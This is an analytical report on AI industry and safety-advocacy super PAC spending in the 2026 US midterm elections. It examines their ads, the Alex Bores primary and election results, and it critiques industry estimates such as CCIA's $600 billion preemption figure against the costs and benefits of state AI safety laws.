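While AI companies lobbied Congress to override state laws, their investors and executives spent tens of millions of dollars to influence congressional elections. The largest of their super PAC networks, Leading the Future, launched in late August 2025, eight weeks after the Senate rejected the moratorium. In a statement that appeared in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), the network listed its first supporters as Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity.

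Two political consultants, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, lead the network. Moffatt's firm has worked for much of the Republican leadership in Congress, and Vlasto was once press secretary to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer. The network's super PACs include American Mission, which supports Republicans, and Think Big, which supports Democrats. Build American AI, a nonprofit in the network, pays for ads about AI policy and does not have to name its donors.

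The founders hoped to repeat the success of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency committee that a16z had helped fund, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes Fairshake's method as raising a huge amount of money, using it to punish candidates who want stricter rules, and giving some to allies in both parties. But AI was a harder cause to promote than cryptocurrency. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) points out that only a small minority of Americans own cryptocurrency, while public anger at the AI industry was growing faster than many in either party had expected.

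Leading the Future's claimed fundraising totals probably include pledges. It announced more than $100 million at its launch, and Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that the network claimed to have raised more than $140 million. The Texas Tribune reported that it had raised a little over $50 million by the end of 2025, and Brockman later backed out of a planned $25 million donation.

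Meta set up its own committees, mainly for state elections. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reported that one of them, the American Technology Excellence Project, aimed in part to counter state regulation of AI. Another operates only in California. A Meta-backed committee spent more than $1.2 million on state primaries in Texas, where the company owns data centers.

Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, started a separate $100 million campaign to promote President Trump's AI policies, according to MediaPost's *Group Initiates $100M Ad Campaign Promoting Trump's AI Agenda*. The Next Web names the Winklevoss twins, both cryptocurrency investors, among the reported donors to his group, Innovation Council Action.

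### Groups that wanted stricter rules

Public First was the main network on the other side. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded it in late 2025. Like Leading the Future, it has a nonprofit, Public First Action, and a super PAC for each party, Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC.

Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others spent heavily against AI regulation (WYSU, 2026). By the time Scripps News published *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to the super PAC.

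Anthropic stipulated that its donation could not pay for election campaigns. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* found that the nonprofit passed nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC in one quarter. That money could have come from other donors, so the transfer doesn't show that anyone broke the condition. But the condition limits election spending less than it might seem to, because a gift that pays for public education leaves more of the other donations free for elections.

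Guardrails Alliance, a smaller super PAC backed by tech workers, launched in June 2026 to oppose the industry's committees. It supports strong safety rules and workers' rights.

Leading the Future and Public First both accepted some guardrails, including protections for children online, according to a CNBC article that Rep. Lieu's office reposted. They differed most on whether a national framework should replace state AI laws, as Leading the Future wanted, or states should keep their authority over AI, as Public First wanted. But Public First's Republican arm spent about $234,000 on Alex Mealer, a Texas candidate who told The Texas Tribune that she wanted uniform rules across the country.

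### What Leading the Future told donors and reporters

Leading the Future made the abundance argument openly in its launch statement. It said that AI was helping people work more efficiently and promised to promote policies that "unlock the transformative and economic benefits of AI", which is the benefit claim. It also made the obstruction claim, saying it would oppose policies that "make it harder to bring AI's benefits into the world". It did not make the weighing claim, because it did not mention any harm that a safety law might prevent. It also promised to oppose policies that helped China overtake the United States.

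Moffatt and Vlasto were just as optimistic in interviews. Moffatt told Fox News that the super PAC network's candidates would help bring about a "stronger, more prosperous future" (*AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*).

In the summer of 2026, the network's leaders began to talk more about protection. Vlasto said in June that the network would back candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". In September, Moffatt spoke of "responsible policies that protect workers, families, and communities", as quoted in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The network still wanted federal rules to replace state ones, but its leaders apparently no longer thought promises of growth were enough.

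### Build American AI's advertisements

Build American AI began a $10 million campaign in November 2025 for a national policy that would override the patchwork of state laws, Newsio (2025) reported. The group had seemed the part of the network best placed to tell the public about AI's benefits. When it launched the month before, Moffatt and Vlasto promised to "aggressively highlight the opportunities AI creates for workers and communities", according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

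Many of Build American AI's other ads were meant to recruit supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* describes ads that asked people for their contact details to help the industry "beat China" and "keep AI innovation and jobs here at home." By early March 2026, the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on such ads and claimed more than 500,000 "grassroots" advocates, or roughly a dollar each. Responding to an ad about jobs or China is weak evidence that someone opposes state safety laws, though the people on the list may well be real.

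Some of the ads could have attracted people who wanted more regulation. One said "Congress must act now", but Transformer found no detailed proposal for what Congress should do. Apart from the privacy policy, the only mention of regulation it found on the group's website was in a template letter to legislators about clearing away "unnecessary regulations".

Build American AI also paid social media influencers. *WIRED* uncovered the campaign, and The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ* summarizes it in Russian. At first, lifestyle influencers posted about American innovation. One, with 1.4 million followers, wrote that investment in American technology would create jobs and a bright future for everyone. Marketing agencies then offered influencers $5,000 per TikTok video about the threat from China. In a suggested script, the speaker warned that if China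 won the AI race, it could get her personal data and her children's, and take American jobs. OpenAI told *WIRED* that it had no corporate ties to Build American AI or Leading the Future and had not funded them.

The first batch of posts made a vague claim about benefits, and the second made the argument about China. Neither batch explained how a state law would take anything away from viewers.

By August 2026, Build American AI had about $50 million in cash but faced opposition to data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI models, which had become a major election issue. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported that the group would advertise in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. Its message was that the country could build AI infrastructure while protecting families and the environment, and that construction "must benefit communities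 first". It praised Texas's approach of making companies pay for the infrastructure they use. These promises are more concrete than curing diseases, because residents can check their electricity bills and local tax revenue. But they concern where to build data centers rather than safety laws for AI models.

### Candidate advertisements that left out AI

The super PACs spent most of their money on ads about particular candidates, and most of these ads did not mention AI. American Mission spent about $372,000 to air an ad in which it called Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress in Texas, a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior". The closest the ad came to AI was a line about investing in technology to "defeat China". In another ad, American Mission promised that Jessica Steinmann would "promote and advance American innovation", support the police and make life more affordable.

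Public First's super PACs used the same tactic. NBC News found that early ads from the AI-funded groups were about immigration enforcement, Trump and health care. Few people would guess from names like Jobs and Democracy PAC that the committees were about AI.

Carson explained this by telling NBC News that AI "isn't the first thing on every voter's mind", according to the blog Intelligibberish (2026). Groups trying to elect a particular candidate normally reason this way, because ads work best when they address something voters already care about. The Texas Tribune suggested another reason, that polls showed most voters were skeptical of AI and did not want data centers nearby. Carson's reason applies equally to both networks, but the Tribune's applies mainly to Leading the Future, because Public First could tell voters that its candidates would regulate AI, as it did in the New York race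 described below.

The candidates were partly open about their views. In the AI section of her website, Steinmann called for less regulation so that the United States could dominate China. But many more people see a television ad than read a candidate's website.

In at least one exception, a conservative group called Alliance for a Better Future ran an ad in the Kansas Senate race that promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would try to regulate it "for their benefit". White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, puts AI groups' total spending in that race at $81,000. The Republican they supported lost, but so little spending is a weak test of the message.

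Voters heard about AI largely from politicians who attacked it, because the industry's committees avoided the subject. MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) reported in September that campaigns and outside groups had spent more than $45 million since January on ads mentioning data centers, and that candidates of both parties were treating the centers as an enemy.

### The Alex Bores primary

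Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly and a former computer engineer, was the chief sponsor of the RAISE Act. In 2025, he entered the Democratic primary for the Manhattan House seat that Jerrold Nadler was giving up. That November, Leading the Future made him its first target.

The network's Democratic arm, Think Big, spent about $8 million against Bores. Its ads attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data analysis company, even though Joe Lonsdale, a founding supporter of Leading the Future, co-founded Palantir. The ads also linked Bores to Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive convicted of fraud, whose super PAC had spent $100,000 supporting Bores in 2022. News Times (2026) quotes one of the ads: "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?"

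That question assumes that someone should be shaping AI safety. The ads reported from this race attacked Bores's character and associates. In the reported passages, Think Big never told voters that the RAISE Act would deprive them of a medical treatment or a cheaper service, although it had a clearer reason to say so in this race than in any other.

Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores, and its ads presented the RAISE Act as the reason to elect him. Sledge, using campaign finance records, puts the two networks' combined spending on the race at $21.3 million, slightly less than the other estimates. By either figure, this primary accounted for more than 40% of the networks' total spending on congressional primaries.

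Bores lost on June 23, 2026, finishing second to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly. Leading the Future had defeated its best-known opponent, but both candidates supported the RAISE Act. Lasher had co-sponsored it and supported a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. He also campaigned on AI safety.

It is also unclear whether the attacks hurt Bores. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin wanted stricter AI laws, so he had an interest in this explanation. But Weigel had written in November 2025 that Bores was nowhere near the front of the field until the network singled him out. The attacks brought him national attention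 and, later, $15 million of support that he probably would not have received otherwise.

The attacks may still have cost him votes at the end. Both sides were spending heavily at the same time, so the effect of the attacks cannot be separated from the effect of the attention they brought him using the result alone. He lost with nearly twice as much AI money behind him as against him, which should make both networks' donors cautious.

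The race had larger effects on Leading the Future. Afterward, OpenAI employees objected so strongly to Brockman's donations that he withdrew the additional $25 million. Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself in October and said through a spokesperson he would not give again. That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms*).

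### How many of their candidates won in November?

Leading the Future did very well by win rate, the simplest measure. According to a Bloomberg report in NDTV Profit, 41 of its 48 congressional candidates had won, with two races still uncalled. One was the Mississippi Senate race, where the network supported the Republican incumbent, Cindy Hyde-Smith. Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* later listed Mississippi among the states where Democrats won, so the final count should be 41 or 42 of 48, or more than 85%.

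Public First won 10 of its 17 races, or 59%. But many of Leading the Future's candidates held safe seats, and a committee can raise its success rate by supporting people who are going to win anyway. For example, Fairshake told a newsletter that it had backed the winner in about 92% of its races. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

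The same correction makes Leading the Future's record look much worse. These are the closely fought general elections that reporters named:

| Candidate backed by Leading the Future | Race | Reported spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham (R) | South Carolina Senate | $4.1 to $4.8 million | Lost |
| Cindy Hyde-Smith (R) | Mississippi Senate | Not reported separately | Lost |
| Aaron Flint (R) | Montana's 1st District | About $590,000 | Lost |
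| Laurie Buckhout (R) | North Carolina's 1st District | About $509,000, in the primary | Lost |
| Jared Moskowitz (D) | Florida's 25th District | Over $300,000, in the primary | Won |

Graham's defeat was the most expensive. She lost even though she was a sitting senator and President Trump had won South Carolina by 18 points in 2024. American Mission and Building the Future, a new super PAC that Build American AI had set up, spent money supporting her. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Estimates of the spending differ, perhaps because some count only one of the two committees or leave out the last few weeks.

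But the November results may not be the fairest test, because the network spent most of its money earlier. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries, where it thought it could do more to make candidates known and shape their views on AI. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. According to Sledge's analysis in late October, 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

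In a safe seat, the primary usually decides who goes to Congress. If American Mission's money won the primary for a candidate like Gober, his victory in November would be a gain for the network even if the general election was easy. American Mission paid for nearly half of the advertising on Gober's side. But supporters of a candidate who is ahead can easily claim credit for the win, and nobody has estimated how many of these candidates would have lost without the network's help.

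Some headlines give totals that combine AI money with cryptocurrency money. White counted $250 million of spending by both industries and found that they lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election. They spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races, but more than $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money in the Ohio Senate race, which Sherrod Brown won. The $74.7 million therefore mostly reflects Fairshake's failure rather than the AI industry's.

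For AI alone, White's tracker counted $79 million in spending across 68 House and Senate seats, including money from groups on both sides of the regulation debate. Bloomberg's figures are higher, at $54 million or more for Leading the Future and $63 million for Public First. The Public First figure comes from the group itself and probably includes spending the tracker leaves out, such as money for state elections or issue advertising.

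Public First's victories included two candidates who had written state AI laws or bills. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat in California after the network gave $3 million to a committee supporting him. Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI Act, defeated a Republican incumbent whom Public First had spent $600,000 opposing. These wins matter more for AI policy than the network's success rate, because both men will enter Congress knowing the subject in detail.

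### Did voters reject the industry's case?

The evidence is mixed for Carson's boast that the results were "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

Democrats won almost everywhere, for many reasons. The Straits Times' *Spending binge by Musk, crypto and AI hit voter wall* points out that the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and that voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. In the CNN poll that Scripps News reported, 98% of people who voted for Democratic House candidates disapproved of Trump. From a list that did not include AI, 47% of these voters chose the state of democracy as the country's top issue and 36% chose the economy.

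The wave also hurt Republicans backed by the other network, Public First. Stan cites *Fortune*'s finding that, in the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost. In Alabama's 2nd District, for example, Public First spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques in the Republican primary, and he lost in November. If voters were mainly punishing opposition to AI regulation, Public First's Republicans should have done better than Leading the Future's. But a voter who had seen only ads about Trump or immigration would have had little idea which network opposed regulation.

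Still, public opinion had turned against AI. Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said that AI would harm society more than it helped, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reported that a majority agreed. A year earlier, Fox News' *How do voters feel about AI?* had found that 50% of registered voters thought AI was good for daily life, but only 37% thought it was good for society. They also expected, by 58% to 10%, that AI would eliminate more jobs than it created within five years.

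These answers are a serious problem for the abundance argument as a campaign message. Legislators had mostly accepted the claim about AI's benefits, but most voters had not. An ad warning voters about losing those benefits would first have had to persuade them that the benefits would outweigh the harm.

Gallup's September 2025 survey came closer to testing the weighing claim. In it, 80% of respondents wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more ...". Gallup did not tell them what harm slower development might do, such as delaying a treatment for a disease, and some would probably have answered differently if it had. But it did ask them to accept a delay, which most polls on AI laws have not done.

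The best evidence that AI affected votes concerns data centers. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, cite the NBC exit poll, in which 23% of voters called data centers "crucial" to their choice for Congress and another 33% a "major" factor. Voters approved 40 of 41 local and state measures to restrict data centers. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, written by survey researchers, found that opponents of data centers were more likely to support Democratic candidates even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics.

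That last finding is a correlation from an August survey of 1,000 adults, and some people may have adopted the view of a candidate they already preferred. CBS found that most Republicans also opposed a new data center in their area but voted for Republicans anyway. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and some only required local approval or dealt with zoning.

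Opposing a data center is also different from supporting a safety law. In the August survey, 28% of respondents raised environmental concerns about data centers, 10% mentioned utility bills, and 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry. Someone who worries about local water supplies has no particular reason to want OpenAI to publish a safety plan. The votes are therefore better evidence about who bears the burdens of AI than about whether regulation would delay its benefits.

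The argument about China does not seem to have worked any better. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, said in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that "'beat China' did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to". Another Republican strategist who works with technology groups said the party had done a bad job of explaining how its policies would help ordinary Americans. This suggests the industry's allies had neglected the abundance argument, though strategists often blame the message for a defeat when the policy itself was unpopular.

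### Did the money frighten legislators?

A super PAC can lose elections and still influence policy if legislators become afraid of it. White, who tracks the industry's spending, said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one junior member of Congress like Bores would have had little effect on AI law, and that a major aim of the super PACs was to send a message to other candidates. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice, which studies money in politics, told The Texas Tribune that policymakers would probably listen to the industry and might fear angering it.

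This claim is hard to test, because a legislator who decides not to introduce a bill leaves no record. Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas at Austin, doubted that the committees were trying to change minds. He thought they were spending on candidates who already agreed with them. If so, the money would affect policy by helping those candidates get elected, whether or not it frightened anyone else.

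Legislators' public actions suggest that any fear was limited. Leading the Future chose New York, California, Illinois and Ohio for its first operations, and the first three have since enacted frontier safety laws. Illinois did so the month after Bores lost. Governor Hochul weakened the RAISE Act in December 2025, while the network was attacking the bill's sponsor, but there is no direct evidence that she did so because of the network.

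The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, to drop his AI transparency bill. He criticized AI super PACs in his campaign for the state senate and won his primary. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had wanted his state to be the center of AI development, announced a halt to new data center permits as opposition grew. He apparently feared voters more than the industry. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to do the same.

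The network's support also did not guarantee loyalty. It spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, but he came out in favor of state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its top beneficiaries, said AI "could potentially cure cancer, but it could also destroy our kids" and called for federal guardrails.

Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate. The network may have enough allies there to help block a federal law it dislikes, but a national framework that overrides state laws would also need 60 votes.

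## Do the estimates of lost benefits hold up?

Most of the figures campaigners quoted are estimates of what AI will be worth, and very few are estimates of how much of that value a state law would take away.

### Is generative AI worth trillions of dollars a year?

In 2024, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent Newsom an estimate from the consulting firm McKinsey that generative AI "will contribute between $2.6 to $4.4 trillion annually". The estimate came right after a sentence about "America's economic growth".

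McKinsey's 2023 report, *The economic potential of generative AI*, gives that figure for the whole world. McKinsey added up the value of 63 business uses, such as customer service and software development, and wrote that generative AI "could" add that much. The Chamber changed "could" to "will" and did not mention that the total was global. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so its proportional share would be roughly $0.7 to $1.1 trillion a year.

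That is still a very large sum, and it may be too low. McKinsey thought the total would roughly double if it included generative AI built into software that people use for other tasks. AI has also improved greatly since 2023.

Independent forecasts of AI's effect on growth vary widely. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, published by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a University of Pennsylvania research group, Arnon (2025) estimated that AI would make the US economy 1.5% larger by 2035 than it would be without AI, and 3.7% larger by 2075.

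Arnon started with the about 40% of the economy that generative AI could substantially affect. He assumed companies would find it worthwhile to automate 23% of the affected tasks, so AI would change a little under 10% of output at first. He multiplied that share by the savings on those tasks and by the rate at which businesses adopt AI. He based the savings on labor costs falling by 25% now and 40% in later decades.

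The result depends heavily on these inputs. Daron Acemoglu, the MIT economist whose method Arnon adapted, had put the affected share of the economy at only 20%, partly because he left out tasks if AI could do only 50% to 90% of the work. In 2024, Acemoglu and the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel reached very different forecasts with the same formula, according to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. Arnon's forecast could easily be too low, because he took his estimate of savings from studies of much weaker tools than today's, including ChatGPT-3.5, and did not count new products or faster scientific research.

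The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes economic forecasts for Congress, is also cautious. It expects AI to make US output 1% higher by 2036 (Bove, 2026, *Trump's immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce*). According to the think tank AEI, the CBO built a productivity boost of 0.1 percentage points into its growth forecast.

Economists at the Federal Reserve found little effect from AI so far. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that most companies were using AI lightly or not at all, and that the recent rise in US productivity growth probably had older causes. They still thought large and lasting gains were likely.

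Other economists expect more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists between October 2025 and February 2026. Their central forecast was growth of 2.5% a year, compared with about 2% in most government and private forecasts. They gave a 14% chance to very rapid AI progress by 2030. In that case they expected growth of 3.5%, which would make the 2050 economy about $11 trillion a year larger than in their central forecast.

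In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) considered annual growth of 4% to 5% a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. Ten years of 4% growth instead of 2% would leave the economy about 21% larger. They thought growth above 10% was extremely unlikely in that period, although Anthropic's Dario Amodei has said that AI could push it to 10% or 15%.

The benefit claim therefore holds up well, even though the forecasts differ by a factor of 20. The forecasts also leave out much of what campaigners promised, because they measure economic output, which is a poor measure of health. A drug that lets a retired person live another ten years may add little to output.

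### How did CCIA reach $600 billion?

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, made the most ambitious estimate of what state AI laws cost. *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws*, by CCIA's chief economist Trevor Wagener, came out on November 28, 2025, while Congress was considering whether to add preemption to the defense bill. Wagener estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 to 2035, and suggested that the government could use the money to send every adult citizen a $2,500 "AI dividend check".

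About $561 billion of this, or 94%, was extra tax revenue, which Wagener calculated in four steps:

1. He took the CBO's forecast of US output, which rises from $31.3 trillion in 2026 to $43.9 trillion in 2035.
2. He added Arnon's estimate of the gain from AI, spread evenly over the decade. The gain is 0.15% of output in 2026 and reaches 1.5%, or $659 billion, in 2035.
3. He added up the gains for the ten years, which come to about $3.2 trillion.
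4. He multiplied that by 17.3%, the share of output that the federal government has historically collected.

Arnon's 1.5% is the difference between an economy with AI and one without it. In the second step, Wagener mistakenly used it as the difference between an economy with preemption and one without. His total is right only if, without preemption, state laws would cancel all of AI's effect on growth for ten years. He made a weaker claim in his text, that "most" of the benefits would arrive after 2035 without preemption, but he gave no evidence for that either.

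Other forecasts make the assumption look even less plausible. In a very preliminary analysis, Arnon estimated that AI as a whole could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the same ten years, which is less than Wagener expected from preemption alone. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) expected generative AI to speed up productivity growth even though it based its economic forecast on laws in place on December 3, 2025, when Congress had not preempted any state AI law.

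The other $39 billion was savings on federal contracts. Wagener assumed that AI makes workers 15% more productive and that preemption would increase contractors' use of AI by 20%. Together these would cut 3% from $1.3 trillion of spending on professional services. He gave no source for the 20%, and the figure contradicts the larger part of his estimate, which attributes all of AI's gain to preemption. If preemption accounted for only 20% of the gain there too, the extra tax revenue would be about $112 billion and the total about $151 billion.

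The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions. The second, third and fourth rows each include the changes from the rows above.

| Assumptions | Tax revenue | Contract savings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCIA's own | $561 billion | $39 billion | $600 billion |
| Preemption accounts for half of AI's effect on output | $281 billion | $39 billion | $320 billion |
| AI's effect on output is also half as large | $140 billion | $39 billion | $179 billion |
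| Both assumptions about contractors are also halved | $140 billion | $10 billion | $150 billion |
| CCIA's own, except that preemption accounts for 1% of AI's gains | $6 billion | $2 billion | $8 billion |

Wagener used the lowest of four forecasts of AI's economic effect, which ranged from about $660 billion to $5.3 trillion a year by 2035. But the share of the gain that depends on preemption affects his estimate just as much, and he set that share at its maximum.

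In CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), published in May while the House moratorium was before Congress, he had estimated savings of up to $269 billion. He assumed a larger effect on growth than he did in November, 0.4 percentage points a year, but counted each year's extra growth only once. In November he let the gains build up from year to year, which is the better method. The total more than doubled in six months, mostly because of this change in method rather than anything the states had done.

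Wagener gave plausible reasons why state laws could slow adoption. Software companies may spend time on features and contracts for particular states, and each state's market may become less attractive. Insurers may also refuse to cover a whole category of AI tools because of the risk of lawsuits. The insurance problem is the most persuasive reason, because one large state could affect products sold everywhere. But Wagener did not estimate how long products would be delayed, which could be a week or five years.

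The figure remains in use. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (November 2026) said it rests on the group's own assumptions, "not on an independent estimate".

### How many state laws regulate frontier developers?

CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, using data from the National Conference of State Legislatures. Wagener warned that each state could pass two or three more laws a year until AI innovation slowed "to a crawl".

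The numbers are accurate but a poor measure of the burden on AI developers. The data were last updated on July 10, 2025, before the governors of California and New York signed SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so the 131 laws apparently include neither. Texas had enacted the most laws, with 12, followed by North Dakota and Utah with ten each. California had enacted three.

Many of these laws do not restrict AI companies. MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025) found that the largest group dealt with deepfakes. Another 13 dealt with state governments' own use of AI, including a Texas law that requires training for some state employees. The Institute for Family Studies used an even broader definition and counted 276 enacted bills, including state budgets that paid for AI research and would probably speed AI up.

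*The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) covers only bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. Gluck, Do and Rice found 210 of these. By October, about 20 that directly affected companies had become law or were waiting for a governor's decision. Only 2.9% of the bills in the sample (six or seven) were mainly about frontier or foundation models. Another 5.4% were classed separately as AI safety bills.

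Even some critics of state regulation qualify the figure of 1,000 bills. Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047 and later worked in the White House science office, wrote in *What's up with the States?* that it was accurate but needed "some nuance". The Consumer Federation of America (2025) cites his view that only a few dozen of the bills were substantive regulation.

The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois also have much in common, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. They differ on matters such as reporting deadlines and audits.

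A developer can usually deal with differences between state laws by following the strictest rule, so each law adds to the cost of compliance without contradicting the others. CCIA warned that conflicting rules would force companies to choose between states, but it did not name two laws that conflicted.

A few laws can still do a lot of damage. A single badly designed California law could slow every leading developer, and the other 1,133 bills would hardly matter. The industry would have a stronger case if it named such a law and measured its effect.

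### What does compliance cost, and who pays?

The best argument about compliance costs is that they burden small companies more, because reading a new law, hiring a lawyer and setting up a process cost about the same whether a company has ten employees or 10,000. Andreessen Horowitz made this point about SB 1047, adding that even well-funded startups spend most of their money on computing power.

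Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, estimated that California's new rules on algorithms, privacy and cybersecurity would cost a small business in the state nearly $16,000 a year. In the Chamber's survey, 65% of small businesses were worried about the cost of conflicting state and local AI laws. A third said they would use AI less if they had to follow rules like those in California and Colorado, and another fifth said they would be less likely to use it at all.

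For a shop with $200,000 in annual revenue, $16,000 would be 8% of that, enough to offset most of what an AI tool could save it. If many shops gave up AI for this reason, the public would lose some of AI's benefits. But the example is not very typical, because California's privacy law mostly covers businesses with more than about $26 million in revenue or a large trade in personal data. Owners may also act differently after reading the rules than they say they would in a survey.

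The Chamber also estimated the effect of applying Colorado's 2024 AI Act nationwide. It started from a projection by the Common Sense Institute, a Colorado think tank, that the law would reduce productivity in the state by 1%. On that basis, Crenshaw and Richards wrote that the country could lose up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in output by 2030 under a national version of the law.

The starting assumption is doubtful. Arnon's yearly figures imply that AI will have raised productivity by only about 0.6% by 2030, so the losses from Colorado's law would have had to exceed AI's expected gains. A larger estimate of AI's benefits would make the assumption easier to defend. Colorado replaced the law before it took effect, so nobody can now check the prediction.

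None of these estimates covers a frontier safety law like SB 53, which places no duties on a shop that uses a chatbot. If a developer just above that law's $500 million revenue threshold needed ten extra employees to comply, at $300,000 each, the $3 million cost would be about 0.6% of its revenue. For a developer with ten times the revenue, the same cost would be about 0.06%.

Small businesses could still be hurt indirectly if developers raised their prices or withheld a model. A price increase on this scale would be hard to notice, especially while competition and better technology are making AI cheaper. A withheld model would be a larger loss, but SB 53 does not prohibit releases.

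### How much safety would justify a delay?

A simple calculation shows what the weighing claim requires. Leaving aside everything that is hard to price, a safety law is worth having if:

**fall in the probability of a disaster × cost of the disaster > yearly benefit of AI × delay in years + compliance costs**

Suppose a law delays all AI progress by one day. On every later date, people have the AI they would otherwise have had the day before. By any given year, the total loss is about one day of benefits at that year's level.

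By McKinsey's figures, that day costs $7 to $12 billion. A law that reduced the risk of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points would offset that loss, not counting compliance costs. The table shows the same calculation with other estimates.

| Estimate of AI's benefit | Yearly benefit | Cost of one day's delay | Reduction in the risk of a $1 trillion disaster that would offset it |
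|---|---|---|---|
| CBO forecast reported by Bove, US in 2036 | About $450 billion | $1.2 billion | 0.12 percentage points |
| Arnon, US in 2035 | $659 billion | $1.8 billion | 0.18 percentage points |
| McKinsey, worldwide | $2.6 to $4.4 trillion | $7 to $12 billion | 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points |
| Low end of Moll and Imas's range, US after ten years | About $9.4 trillion | $26 billion | 2.6 percentage points |

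These numbers are illustrative rather than a forecast, but they show that the abundance argument can be correct. By McKinsey's figures, a three-month delay to all of AI's benefits would cost $650 billion to $1.1 trillion. Preventing a $1 trillion disaster could hardly justify that delay, even if the disaster were otherwise certain. California's definition of catastrophic risk begins at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and preventing a disaster at the bottom of that range would not justify even a one-day delay.

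Including health benefits would strengthen the industry's argument. About 8,400 people die in the United States every day. If AI eventually prevented 1% of those deaths, each day of delay would mean about 84 more deaths. At $13 million per life, close to the value that US regulators use, that would add about $1.1 billion to the cost of each day of delay.

The possibility of a larger disaster favors safety laws. A severe engineered pandemic could cost far more than $1 trillion, and as the cost rises, the reduction in risk needed to justify a delay falls proportionally. At McKinsey's figures, a one-day delay would be justified if it reduced the probability of a $10 trillion disaster by only 0.07 to 0.12 percentage points.

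A frontier safety law would also be very unlikely to delay all of AI's benefits. If it delayed one developer's newest model, people could still use that developer's older models and its competitors' new ones. A hospital that already used AI to read scans would lose nothing. The actual loss from a day's delay would then be a small fraction of the figures in the table.

A law that only requires disclosure may cause almost no delay, so the main cost left to count is compliance. If ten developers each spent $10 million a year complying with SB 53, the $100 million total would be worth paying as long as the law reduced the yearly risk of a $1 trillion disaster by one in 10,000.

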